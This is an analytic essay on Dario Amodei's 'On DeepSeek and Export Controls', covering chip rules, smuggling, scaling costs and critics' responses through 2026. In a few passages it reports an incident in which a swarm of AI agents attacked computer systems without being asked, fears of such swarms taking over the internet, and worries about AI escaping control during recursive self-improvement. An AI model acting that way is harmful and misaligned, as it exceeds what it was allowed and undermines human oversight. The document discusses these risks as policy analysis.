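# Dario Amodei's essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" and the debate over it

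## The DeepSeek releases and Amodei's case for chip controls

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" on 29 January 2025. The essay concerns US export controls, which ban or require licenses for foreign sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nine days earlier, a small Chinese company, DeepSeek, had released a model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost very little. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, but Amodei disagreed. He argued that the supply of chips would decide whether China, as well as the US and its allies, had extremely powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

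### DeepSeek and the chip rules

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any US restrictions, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the model DeepSeek-V3. Its technical paper reported 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That sum covers only the final, successful training run, not the experiments that led up to it. Most headlines were less careful about this distinction, though DeepSeek's paper was perfectly clear about it, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

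R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart and Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street, according to the wire report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Investors worried that if good models were this cheap, the world would need fewer chips.

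If a Chinese company could do so much with so little, denying China chips looked pointless. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published the same day as Amodei's essay, argued that the controls might even be speeding China up, because engineers who are short of computing power learn to use it well. In an AFP report that day, *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*, Hotham (2025) wrote that the curbs may have "inadvertently fuelled" DeepSeek's success. The timing was awkward for Washington. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) point out in *Silent Saboteurs* that the Commerce Department had published its most ambitious chip rule yet, the AI Diffusion Framework, only a week before R1's release.

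On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first package of controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It covered advanced chips, supercomputers, and the equipment China might use to make such chips itself. The rules set limits on an AI chip's processing power and interconnect speed (the rate at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips), but a chip that stayed under either limit could still go to China. Nvidia then produced chips that met this condition. CSIS reports that it turned its A100 into a legal "A800" by blowing electrical fuses on finished chips, and that the H800, the Chinese version of its newer H100, took only minor re-engineering. US officials had assumed that a new chip for China would take years. They recognised the mistake by December 2022 but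 did not correct it until October 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected its rules in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It dropped interconnect speed as a test, added a limit on performance density, and extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much weaker in raw computation and remained legal. The bureau added rules in December 2024 on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and in January 2025 on the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Diffusion Framework, also issued in January 2025, targeted smuggling and the data centres that Chinese entities were building in third countries.

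On 6 January 2025, before DeepSeek became famous, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, an op-ed in which Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming administration to tighten the controls. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and they asked the government to track chip exports and set security conditions for foreign data centres. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek in effect defends the op-ed's position in light of the news from the following three weeks.

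### Scaling, multipliers and the second stage of training

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* explains how AI models improve before it turns to policy, and its policy argument depends on that explanation at every step. Amodei starts with scaling laws, the regularity that models get smoothly better as more computing power ("compute") and data go into training them. He co-wrote the original 2020 scaling-laws paper, as Willison (2025) noted in a blog post linking to the essay. In the essay's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

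The curve also shifts as researchers find ways to get the same result from less compute. Amodei calls each of these a compute multiplier. A 2x multiplier halves the cost, bringing the 40% model down to $5 million. He says every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of 2x, and occasionally finds one of 10x. In 2020, his team estimated that better algorithms alone shifted the curve by 1.68x a year. In 2025, he guessed that the yearly shift was about 4x, including gains from efficiency and hardware.

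The third element is a change in what companies scale. From 2020 to 2023 nearly all the compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. During 2024 companies added a serious second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and teaches the model to write out chains of reasoning. V3 was a pretrained model, and R1 was V3 with the second stage added. Because that stage was new, everyone's spending on it was still small, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point" because for a short time several companies could build good reasoning models, provided they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected this to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the second stage.

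Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low cost was in line with the ongoing decline in AI costs, and that what was new was that a Chinese company had got there first.

### From cheaper models to two possible worlds

The policy argument has four premises, and they are of very different strength.

Amodei first argues that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the saving on a better model. In his illustrative figures, a $10 million model might solve 40% of important coding tasks. A lab that doubled its efficiency could get the same result for $5 million, or spend the full $10 million and reach about 46%, if the curve is smooth between his points. He thinks the value of more intelligence is enormous, so he expects labs to always choose the better model and demand for chips not to fall. Early evidence supported him. CSIS reports that after the DeepSeek news, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced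 plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2024, and that the price of renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud rose.

Amodei's argument also implies, though he does not say so, that efficiency gains shared by every lab leave the performance gap between them unchanged. On his curve, a lab with ten times the compute of another stays 20 points ahead whether training is expensive or cheap. If efficiency improves fourfold a year for both labs and their budgets stay fixed, the lab with less compute reaches any given level about 20 months after the other. A two-year lead would take sixteen times the compute. Cheap training is therefore no reason to drop the controls, but it also does not turn a modest advantage in chips into a long lead.

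Amodei then forecasts that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026-2027. He does not explain how he arrived at these figures or the date. In an interview soon after the essay, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked him about Nvidia's argument that controls create customers for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. His argument therefore depends heavily on the date, and it gives readers who expect such AI in the 2040s little reason to support the controls.

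Amodei's premise about supply is that several American companies will "definitely" have their millions of chips, while China will have them only if the controls fail. He addresses China's own production in a footnote, repeating the op-ed's argument that Huawei's Ascend chips are much less capable than Nvidia's and that China may be unable to make enough of them. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim offered some support in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), noting that Huawei's Ascend 910B improved on its predecessor by a factor of only 1.2 while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. They also reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had violated the rules by making at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip dies for Huawei. CSIS favoured controls but thought they could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese smuggling and chipmaking. This is much weaker than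 Amodei's claim that well-enforced controls are the only thing that can keep millions of chips out of China, and the most important factor in what happens next.

Amodei sees two possible worlds, depending on whether China gets the chips. If it does, the world is bipolar, and the US and China both have what he calls "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". He does not expect this balance to hold, because he thinks China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China does not get the chips, the world is unipolar, at least for a while, and only the US and its allies have such systems. Amodei admits that this might not last. But AI systems can eventually help to build better ones, which then build better ones still (recursive self-improvement), so the side that starts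 this process first might turn a short lead into a permanent one. The op-ed had said more mildly that gains in AI "will likely compound on one another".

Critics soon attacked both halves of this premise. Amodei's fear about parity is a judgment about how the Chinese state would allocate its resources, which he asserts in two sentences. His hope about the lead is a technical conjecture, which he hedges with "at least the possibility".

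On ChinaTalk, Amodei gave another reason for wanting a lead, which the essay leaves out. If the US and China are level, neither can slow down to make its systems safe without falling behind. If the US is two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety and still be ahead. Holding China back widens the lead without taking time away from safety work, as speeding up US development would. He added that the plan "may be futile".

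Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. From their interviews, they seemed to him "smart, curious researchers" who wanted to make useful technology. He objected to the government they answer to, which he described as authoritarian, guilty of human rights violations and aggressive abroad. In a footnote he said that the aim was to prevent military dominance. He added that China and other authoritarian countries should share in the benefits of powerful AI for science, medicine and quality of life, but did not say how a country without the chips or the models would get those benefits.

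### Could China smuggle a million chips?

Beyond its four premises, Amodei's case depends on whether governments can keep chips out of a country the size of China. DeepSeek seemed to show that they can't, since it reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, some of them banned from export to China. Amodei replied that smuggling is harder to hide on a larger scale. He put the cost of the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion and five million would cost $100 billion. He argued that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder, and that a million chips are physically awkward to smuggle. On ChinaTalk he gave a higher price for a million chips, tens of billions and "approaching 100 billion". Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about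 $1.6 billion, which implies roughly $30 billion for a million chips.

If anything the comparison flatters the smugglers. Hopper chips come in three kinds, and only one of them had to enter China illegally.

| Chip | How it differs | US rules | Reported number at DeepSeek | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia's full-strength Hopper chip | Barred from China since its release | About 10,000 | Smuggling, or a shell company in a third country |
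| H800 | Same computing power, slower links between chips | Legal until October 2023 | About 10,000 | Bought before the ban |
| H20 | Far less computing power, good at running finished models | Still legal in January 2025 | About 30,000, some perhaps on order | Bought legally |

On these numbers the contraband amounted to some $200 million, and a million smuggled chips would be a hundred times as many.

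However, smuggling can be spread across many places. CSIS cites journalists at The Information, a technology news site, who in 2024 interviewed members of eight separate networks moving H100s into China. Each network had evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. At $20,000 a chip, the eight networks together would have moved at least 40,000 chips, and the reporters are unlikely to have found every network. Ten billion dollars of smuggling might consist of a hundred inconspicuous operations of this size.

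Legal sales were a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s, a chip designed for China, in the previous nine months. That reaches Amodei's threshold without any smuggling, though with a weaker chip. Lin and Heim put the H100's computational performance at 6.7 times the H20's, so a million H20s have the raw power of about 150,000 H100s. But the H20 is much better at running finished models than this ratio implies, because it has ample memory bandwidth, and reasoning systems do a great deal of this kind of work. Amodei wanted the H20 banned, and his argument about scale makes a ban more urgent than pursuing smugglers.

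Amodei also saw the mixture of chips as evidence that the controls were "actually working and adapting". If they had been useless, he reasoned, DeepSeek would probably have had a full fleet of H100s. Instead it had some chips that were likely smuggled, some that it bought before a loophole closed, and many of a kind that Washington had not yet banned. The inference is reasonable but limited. The inventory comes from SemiAnalysis's sources, and DeepSeek never confirmed it. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. The mixture also shows only that the rules changed what DeepSeek bought. For a year they changed it very little, because the H800 was so close to the H100 that, according to CSIS, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese companies could buy the H800.

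### What one company's success can prove

In the Substack essay *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, Chinese commentators accused Amodei of contradicting himself by using an unverified story about smuggled chips to belittle DeepSeek's achievement and then declaring that the controls had not failed. The charge is partly unfair. They say he claimed that all 50,000 chips were smuggled and that V3 could not have cost $6 million, but he treated only the H100s as necessarily smuggled and took the $6 million figure at face value.

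A version of the charge still holds after the correction. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's engineers were "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies", and guessed that the biggest American labs had only two to three times as many chips. He needed this claim to explain how DeepSeek could build such a good model without the controls having failed. In the same passage, he wrote that the controls were working. If the controls were meant to make Chinese companies short of chips, and the leading Chinese company was not very short of them, it is fair to ask what the controls had achieved.

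Amodei answered that the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips. He did not believe that anyone had designed them to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands. Lin and Heim made a similar argument about timing. They said that controls are a cumulative constraint on a country rather than an absolute barrier, and that DeepSeek had acquired its A100s before the first rules and its H800s through a mistake that Washington had since corrected. These arguments remove the contradiction. But if the controls had not yet begun to constrain China, DeepSeek's success is not evidence that they failed or that they work. This defence therefore does not support Amodei's claim that they are "actually working".

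Remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complicate Amodei's account. In July 2024 Liang told a Chinese interviewer, in the translation that appeared as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Amodei and Pottinger's op-ed cited a similar remark by the unnamed head of a leading Chinese AI firm as a sign that the controls were effective. Three weeks later Amodei played the shortage down. Both statements can be true if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but worried about getting the next ten thousand, though the change in emphasis is a little convenient. Liang did not blame chips alone. In the same interview he estimated that Chinese labs needed up to four times the compute of the best foreign ones to get the same result, and he attributed this to weaker model design and training methods and less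 efficient use of data.

Amodei also denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's inventiveness, and he seems about half right. CSIS points out that every leading lab already had good financial reasons to pursue efficiency and was doing so. But many of DeepSeek's techniques are particularly suited to chips with slow links between them, and slower links were the only way in which the H800 was worse than the H100. The controls probably did shape which efficiencies DeepSeek looked for. We can't tell whether they made DeepSeek more efficient overall, because we can't observe what it would have done in 2023 with unlimited H100s.

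The Diplomat (2025) reported that the models had set off an intense debate about whether the controls were effective, and that Amodei was among those who quickly called for stronger ones. Either side can cite the models, because a talented team with some 50,000 Hopper chips, most of them legally bought, ought to produce a strong model whether or not the controls will hold at larger scales. CSIS adds that the proper comparison is with a China that had faced no controls, which might by then have been ahead of the United States, but this is conjecture. DeepSeek did disprove the hope that the October 2022 rules would keep Chinese labs well away from the frontier. Amodei's claim, however, was about the next generation of computing clusters, where he expected the controls to make the gap in chips between DeepSeek and the American labs "grow greatly."

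## What the essay's critics objected to

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who agreed with Amodei about restricting chip exports. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, supported the controls and thought DeepSeek's success was evidence for them, but he was alarmed by how Amodei wanted to use an American lead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubted that a lead of a year or two would decide much. Chinese engineers found the essay petty.

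### A race, and no mention of safety

Mowshowitz read the passage on a unipolar world as a call to race China to recursive self-improvement and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can challenge whoever holds it. He called this jingoism and found it deeply disappointing from the chief executive of Anthropic, which was founded to make AI safe, although he admitted that Amodei had gone nearly as far in earlier writing. The podcast host Nathan Labenz counted 24 uses of "control" in the essay, all referring to export controls, and none of "safety" or "alignment" (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend).

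Mowshowitz's reading goes somewhat beyond the text. Amodei said that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, but he did not urge American labs to speed up the process, and export controls were the only policy he asked for. Still, he considered a lasting lead good and did not discuss how anyone would keep control of AI systems that were designing their own successors. This omission is harder to excuse than most in a short essay on trade policy, because getting such systems first is an advantage only if they obey the people who built them.

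Another objection is that an American lead in AI could provoke China. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself look like a threat to its rivals, who arm in response and leave everyone less safe. The education writer Stefan Bauschard makes this case against a later Amodei essay, and it applies equally to the first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American AI effort, if they believed US companies were close to human-level AI. They would want to act before the advantage became permanent. Amodei counted the possibility of a lasting lead in favour of the controls, but on this view it would also give China a reason to strike early.

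Anthropic gave its fullest answer on 14 May 2026 in a paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In the first scenario, democracies have a commanding lead in the intelligence, adoption and worldwide distribution of AI models. They achieve it by tightening the chip controls, speeding up their own use of AI, and stopping Chinese labs from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. In the second, policymakers loosen the controls or fail to build on the existing lead, and the Chinese Communist Party competes close to the frontier. The AI news site The Decoder reports that the lead in the first scenario is 12 to 24 months. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic thinks the lead would allow time to set norms for AI and give more leverage in safety discussions with Chinese experts. Amodei had already made a similar argument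 on ChinaTalk.

The reasoning is that labs in a close race will cut corners. Ding questions this in a May 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He cites a formal model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In one version, adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capability is low and less dangerous when capability is high. That result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's margin, so it weakens Anthropic's argument but doesn't refute it.

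A bigger weakness is that American labs compete with one another as well as with China. A two-year American lead over DeepSeek would not let Anthropic safely pause for six months if OpenAI would use that time to overtake it. A national lead gives American companies time for safety work only if they slow down together, and Amodei's 2025 essay does not discuss how they might do that.

### Two futures, or many

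Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, wrote a rebuttal to the 2025 essay and later repeated his main points against the 2028 paper. He first objects that the deadline keeps moving. He has worked on AI governance since 2017, and he says people have told him throughout that human-level AI was two years away. He borrows a joke about the basketball player Bruno Caboclo to say that the technology is "always two years away from being two years away". In January 2025 Amodei's critical period was 2026-2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. The two dates are not quite comparable, because Amodei was forecasting when a certain kind of AI would arrive and Anthropic was describing the state of a competition in a given year. But Ding is right that both create the same urgency, and that a policy that makes sense only in an emergency needs good evidence of the emergency.

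His main argument is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that such technologies have historically taken a long time to change economies. Ding looked at more than ten of them in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Armies took decades to feel the full effect of electricity, which mattered more for communication, transport and logistics than for eye-catching weapons. Anthropic's 2028 paper, by contrast, says that a government could deploy a new AI capability for targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms in "weeks, not years". It supports this by discussing the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that reports of AI in drones there are overhyped.

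He is equally sceptical of Amodei's claim that China, given equal models, would pull ahead in using them. He thinks China has a "diffusion deficit". For example, it has strong cloud computing companies such as Alibaba, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry, despite its official policy of fusing the two. This is the best evidence against the bipolar half of Amodei's argument, but it concerns past technologies, and the cloud figure is little guide to how fast an army would take up a weapon that its government badly wanted.

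The natural objection to Ding's argument is that AI could recursively improve itself, and he gives it only a paragraph. He allows that this could make AI different from earlier technologies, then describes an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing environments and feedback loops for AI agents. Ding argues that if a team of three had to reorganise itself that much, a whole economy or army will need a long time to do the same.

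The experiment can also support the opposite conclusion, since the three engineers did reorganise themselves within a single project. More importantly, none of the technologies in Ding's historical examples could help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but AI better than almost all humans at almost all things could do much of the redesigning itself. It still could not build drone factories or train crews overnight, so Ding's timescale seems more plausible for drones than for hacking, which needs little beyond software. On hacking, he also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and notes that when Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, worked with Anthropic's Mythos model, many of its systems proved fairly well hardened.

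In describing his two worlds, Amodei also assumes that each country acts as a unit. Mowshowitz pointed out that several American companies, or a mix of American and Chinese ones, might have very powerful AI at once, and that it was not obvious that governments would control the labs rather than the reverse. Amodei himself counted by company when he told ChinaTalk that three to five US companies could make models at or near the frontier before DeepSeek's rise, and that one Chinese company now could too. Ding adds that the two countries' AI industries are closely linked. The American search company Perplexity lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, and once offered a version of R1 retrained to remove censorship.

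Bauschard makes a related objection to Amodei's later writing. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will keep obeying the states that own them. A defender could answer that using two scenarios simplifies the issue for policymakers, who have to choose between tighter and looser controls whatever the world looks like. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it gives less support to the claim that the choice determines who leads the world.

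### Hawkishness and self-interest

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* says the essay may have drawn more attention in China than in the United States. Its writer belongs to several WeChat groups of leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors, many of whom thought Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out inconvenient facts. One member said that blowing out someone else's candle would not make Amodei's own shine brighter. Another, an engineer, complained that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, were all calling for restrictions on China, and concluded that AI had become a matter of picking sides.

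One engineer wrote a full rebuttal, which many others shared. He agrees with Amodei on more than his tone suggests. Like Amodei, he describes DeepSeek's models as a predictable step on a known path, which took superb engineering but no new science, and which any team with enough money and skill could have taken in 2024 or 2025. But he draws the opposite conclusion about export controls. He argues that AI resembles energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons, because researchers everywhere build on the same published papers, open code and engineering practice. He thinks controls may delay some Chinese breakthroughs in the short term, but that capital, supply chains and China's own hardware will get around them in the long run, and that AI's spread across the world is already irreversible.

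Amodei could accept nearly all of this. He too expected China to catch up in chips eventually, and his argument requires only the short-term delay that the engineer concedes. They disagree about whether a delay of a few years matters, which depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives and whether an early lead compounds. The engineer mentions Amodei's forecast for 2026-2027 but does not argue against it.

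Official criticism came later and was harsher. In September 2026, after Amodei published another essay urging Washington to keep chips from China, the Chinese commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers on the same theme. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as the technology that settles national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

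Western writers had similar complaints. In June 2026 The Decoder described one of Amodei's policy essays as Cold War logic because it presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, separated from autocracies by supply chains and export controls. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. Amodei himself had just told a television interviewer that he had "a hawkish position on China".

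Anthropic does have a commercial interest in export controls, because it gains if Chinese rivals are short of chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had had two profitable quarters, and was beating OpenAI. Anthropic gains even more directly from a crackdown on distillation. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

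None of this shows that the argument is unsound, since the difficulty of smuggling a million chips doesn't depend on what Anthropic earns. But motive matters where readers have to take Amodei's word, as they do for the claims his argument most depends on, that very powerful AI was one or two years away and that it would need millions of chips. Ding complains that policymakers who don't follow the field defer to the company's technical authority. He also says that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic's 2028 paper now work there or hope to, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy. If he is right, the company's claims get less outside scrutiny than their importance calls for.

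Amodei's interview with ChinaTalk partly answers the charge of bad faith. He gave a safety reason for wanting a lead that has nothing to do with profit, and he volunteered that the plan might be futile, which a salesman would be unlikely to do. His op-ed also came before the DeepSeek panic, so he did not invent the position to explain away a rival's success. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because he already knew about the competitor when he wrote the op-ed. He told the interviewer that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year.

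### Slower progress and a wider lead

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which supplied much of what Labenz had found missing. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

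His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The second step addresses the gap in the earlier argument because it would let American labs slow down without losing ground to each other.

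Amodei's view of recursive self-improvement had changed most. In January 2025 he thought it might turn a short American lead into a lasting one. By September 2026 he thought that it could advance faster than people's ability to control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent it from happening in full.

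His view of China had changed much less. In the September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that two months earlier the company had called for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese labs were closing the gap through distillation. Xiang Ligang, another of the researchers in the Global Times, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back.

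The two aims are compatible up to a point. Bauschard quotes Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Suppose American labs are 18 months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese labs carry on as before. The Chinese labs catch up after three years, in which the Americans have made 18 months' worth of progress. The slowdown has delayed American progress by 18 months, the size of the lead, and a gentler or harsher slowdown would produce the same delay by the time the Chinese labs caught up. If chip controls also cut the Chinese pace by a quarter, catching up takes six years and the delay doubles to three years. On this arithmetic, the controls make a long slowdown possible without Chinese labs pulling ahead.

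However, labs give up their lead if they use it to work on safety. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", but this can only be true if China slows down too. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". Anthropic's 2028 paper put the whole lead at 12 to 24 months, even in a future where Washington had closed every major loophole, so the slowdown he wanted would use up all of it. His own company's complaint about distillation partly answers this objection, because if Chinese labs really depend on copying American models, they will slow down when American labs do.

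Some safety researchers think even two years is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, followed by a determined attempt at an international deal. He would fall back on slowing China down only if that failed. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build such AI first. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticizes Amodei from the other side and thinks even his milder plan gives too much away.

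If Lifland is right about the time needed, everything depends on the third step, which the controls may hinder. Ding argues that tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments come to verify agreements through the chips themselves. China has little reason to accept inspection through American hardware that it is not allowed to buy. Rivals can cooperate on safety while restricting trade, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms-control treaties in the 1970s, and Amodei could point to a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had agreed on with China that autumn. But a hotline requires very little of either side, while an agreement to slow down would require China to accept limits while it was behind. Amodei, who wants to maintain export controls throughout, has not said what China would get in return.

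## Whether DeepSeek's low cost was on trend

Amodei's case for the controls requires DeepSeek-V3's low cost to have been in line with the existing decline in AI costs. If V3 cost far less than that trend predicted, his forecast that very powerful AI will need millions of chips may be much too high, and withholding chips would matter less. Even the Chinese engineer who wrote the widely shared rebuttal thought V3 was a predictable step. Enough figures are public for a rough test of whether V3's cost was on trend.

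### What the $6 million paid for

The $5.576 million figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which assumes that chips rent for $2 an hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) took 2.664 million hours of chip time, teaching the model to handle long documents took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, and pretraining took less than two months.

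Mowshowitz pointed out in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* that DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster instead of renting the chips, and that the cluster cost far more than $5.5 million to assemble. At the $20,000 a chip implied by Amodei's figures, 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million. An hourly price is a fair way to cost a single training run, but it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to repeat it. Besides the earlier experiments, the $5.5 million figure omits the engineers' pay and the cost of assembling the data. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from its R1 series during the final tuning, and 5,000 hours is almost certainly too little to include making that model.

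The 2,048 chips were about 4% of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had. Amodei valued the 50,000 at about $1 billion and used that figure to argue that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from an American lab's. The comparison favors his argument a little, because Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent fund, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Still, comparing $6 million with the billions spent by American companies meant comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of a whole business.

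The $6 million figure looks sound. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Amodei had accepted the figure, though he noted that outsiders could verify V3's size but not how much data it was trained on. The same formulas give about 13.4 trillion tokens for a model that large, so DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion is at least plausible.

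Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in two areas. One was mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so a training step takes far less computation than the model's size suggests. Such models work badly when some experts are overloaded and others sit idle. Earlier designs penalised imbalance during training, but the penalty could make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced it with a small adjustable bias for each expert, which the training system lowered whenever that expert was overloaded.

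The other was the key-value cache. While a model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek compressed these into one short vector per token. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes of memory instead of 52. This makes V3 cheaper to run but does little to explain its low training cost. The training savings came from mixture of experts, from doing much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and from keeping the chips busy while data moved between them. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert wrote that only three to five other laboratories in the world had done this kind of optimisation well.

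### Amodei's calculation

Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He assumed that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 4x a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9-12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost 3-4x less. He judged V3 to be about 2x behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, meaning that a lab could match V3 with half the compute it would need to match Sonnet. Multiplying the two factors, he said it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about 8x less than Sonnet. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

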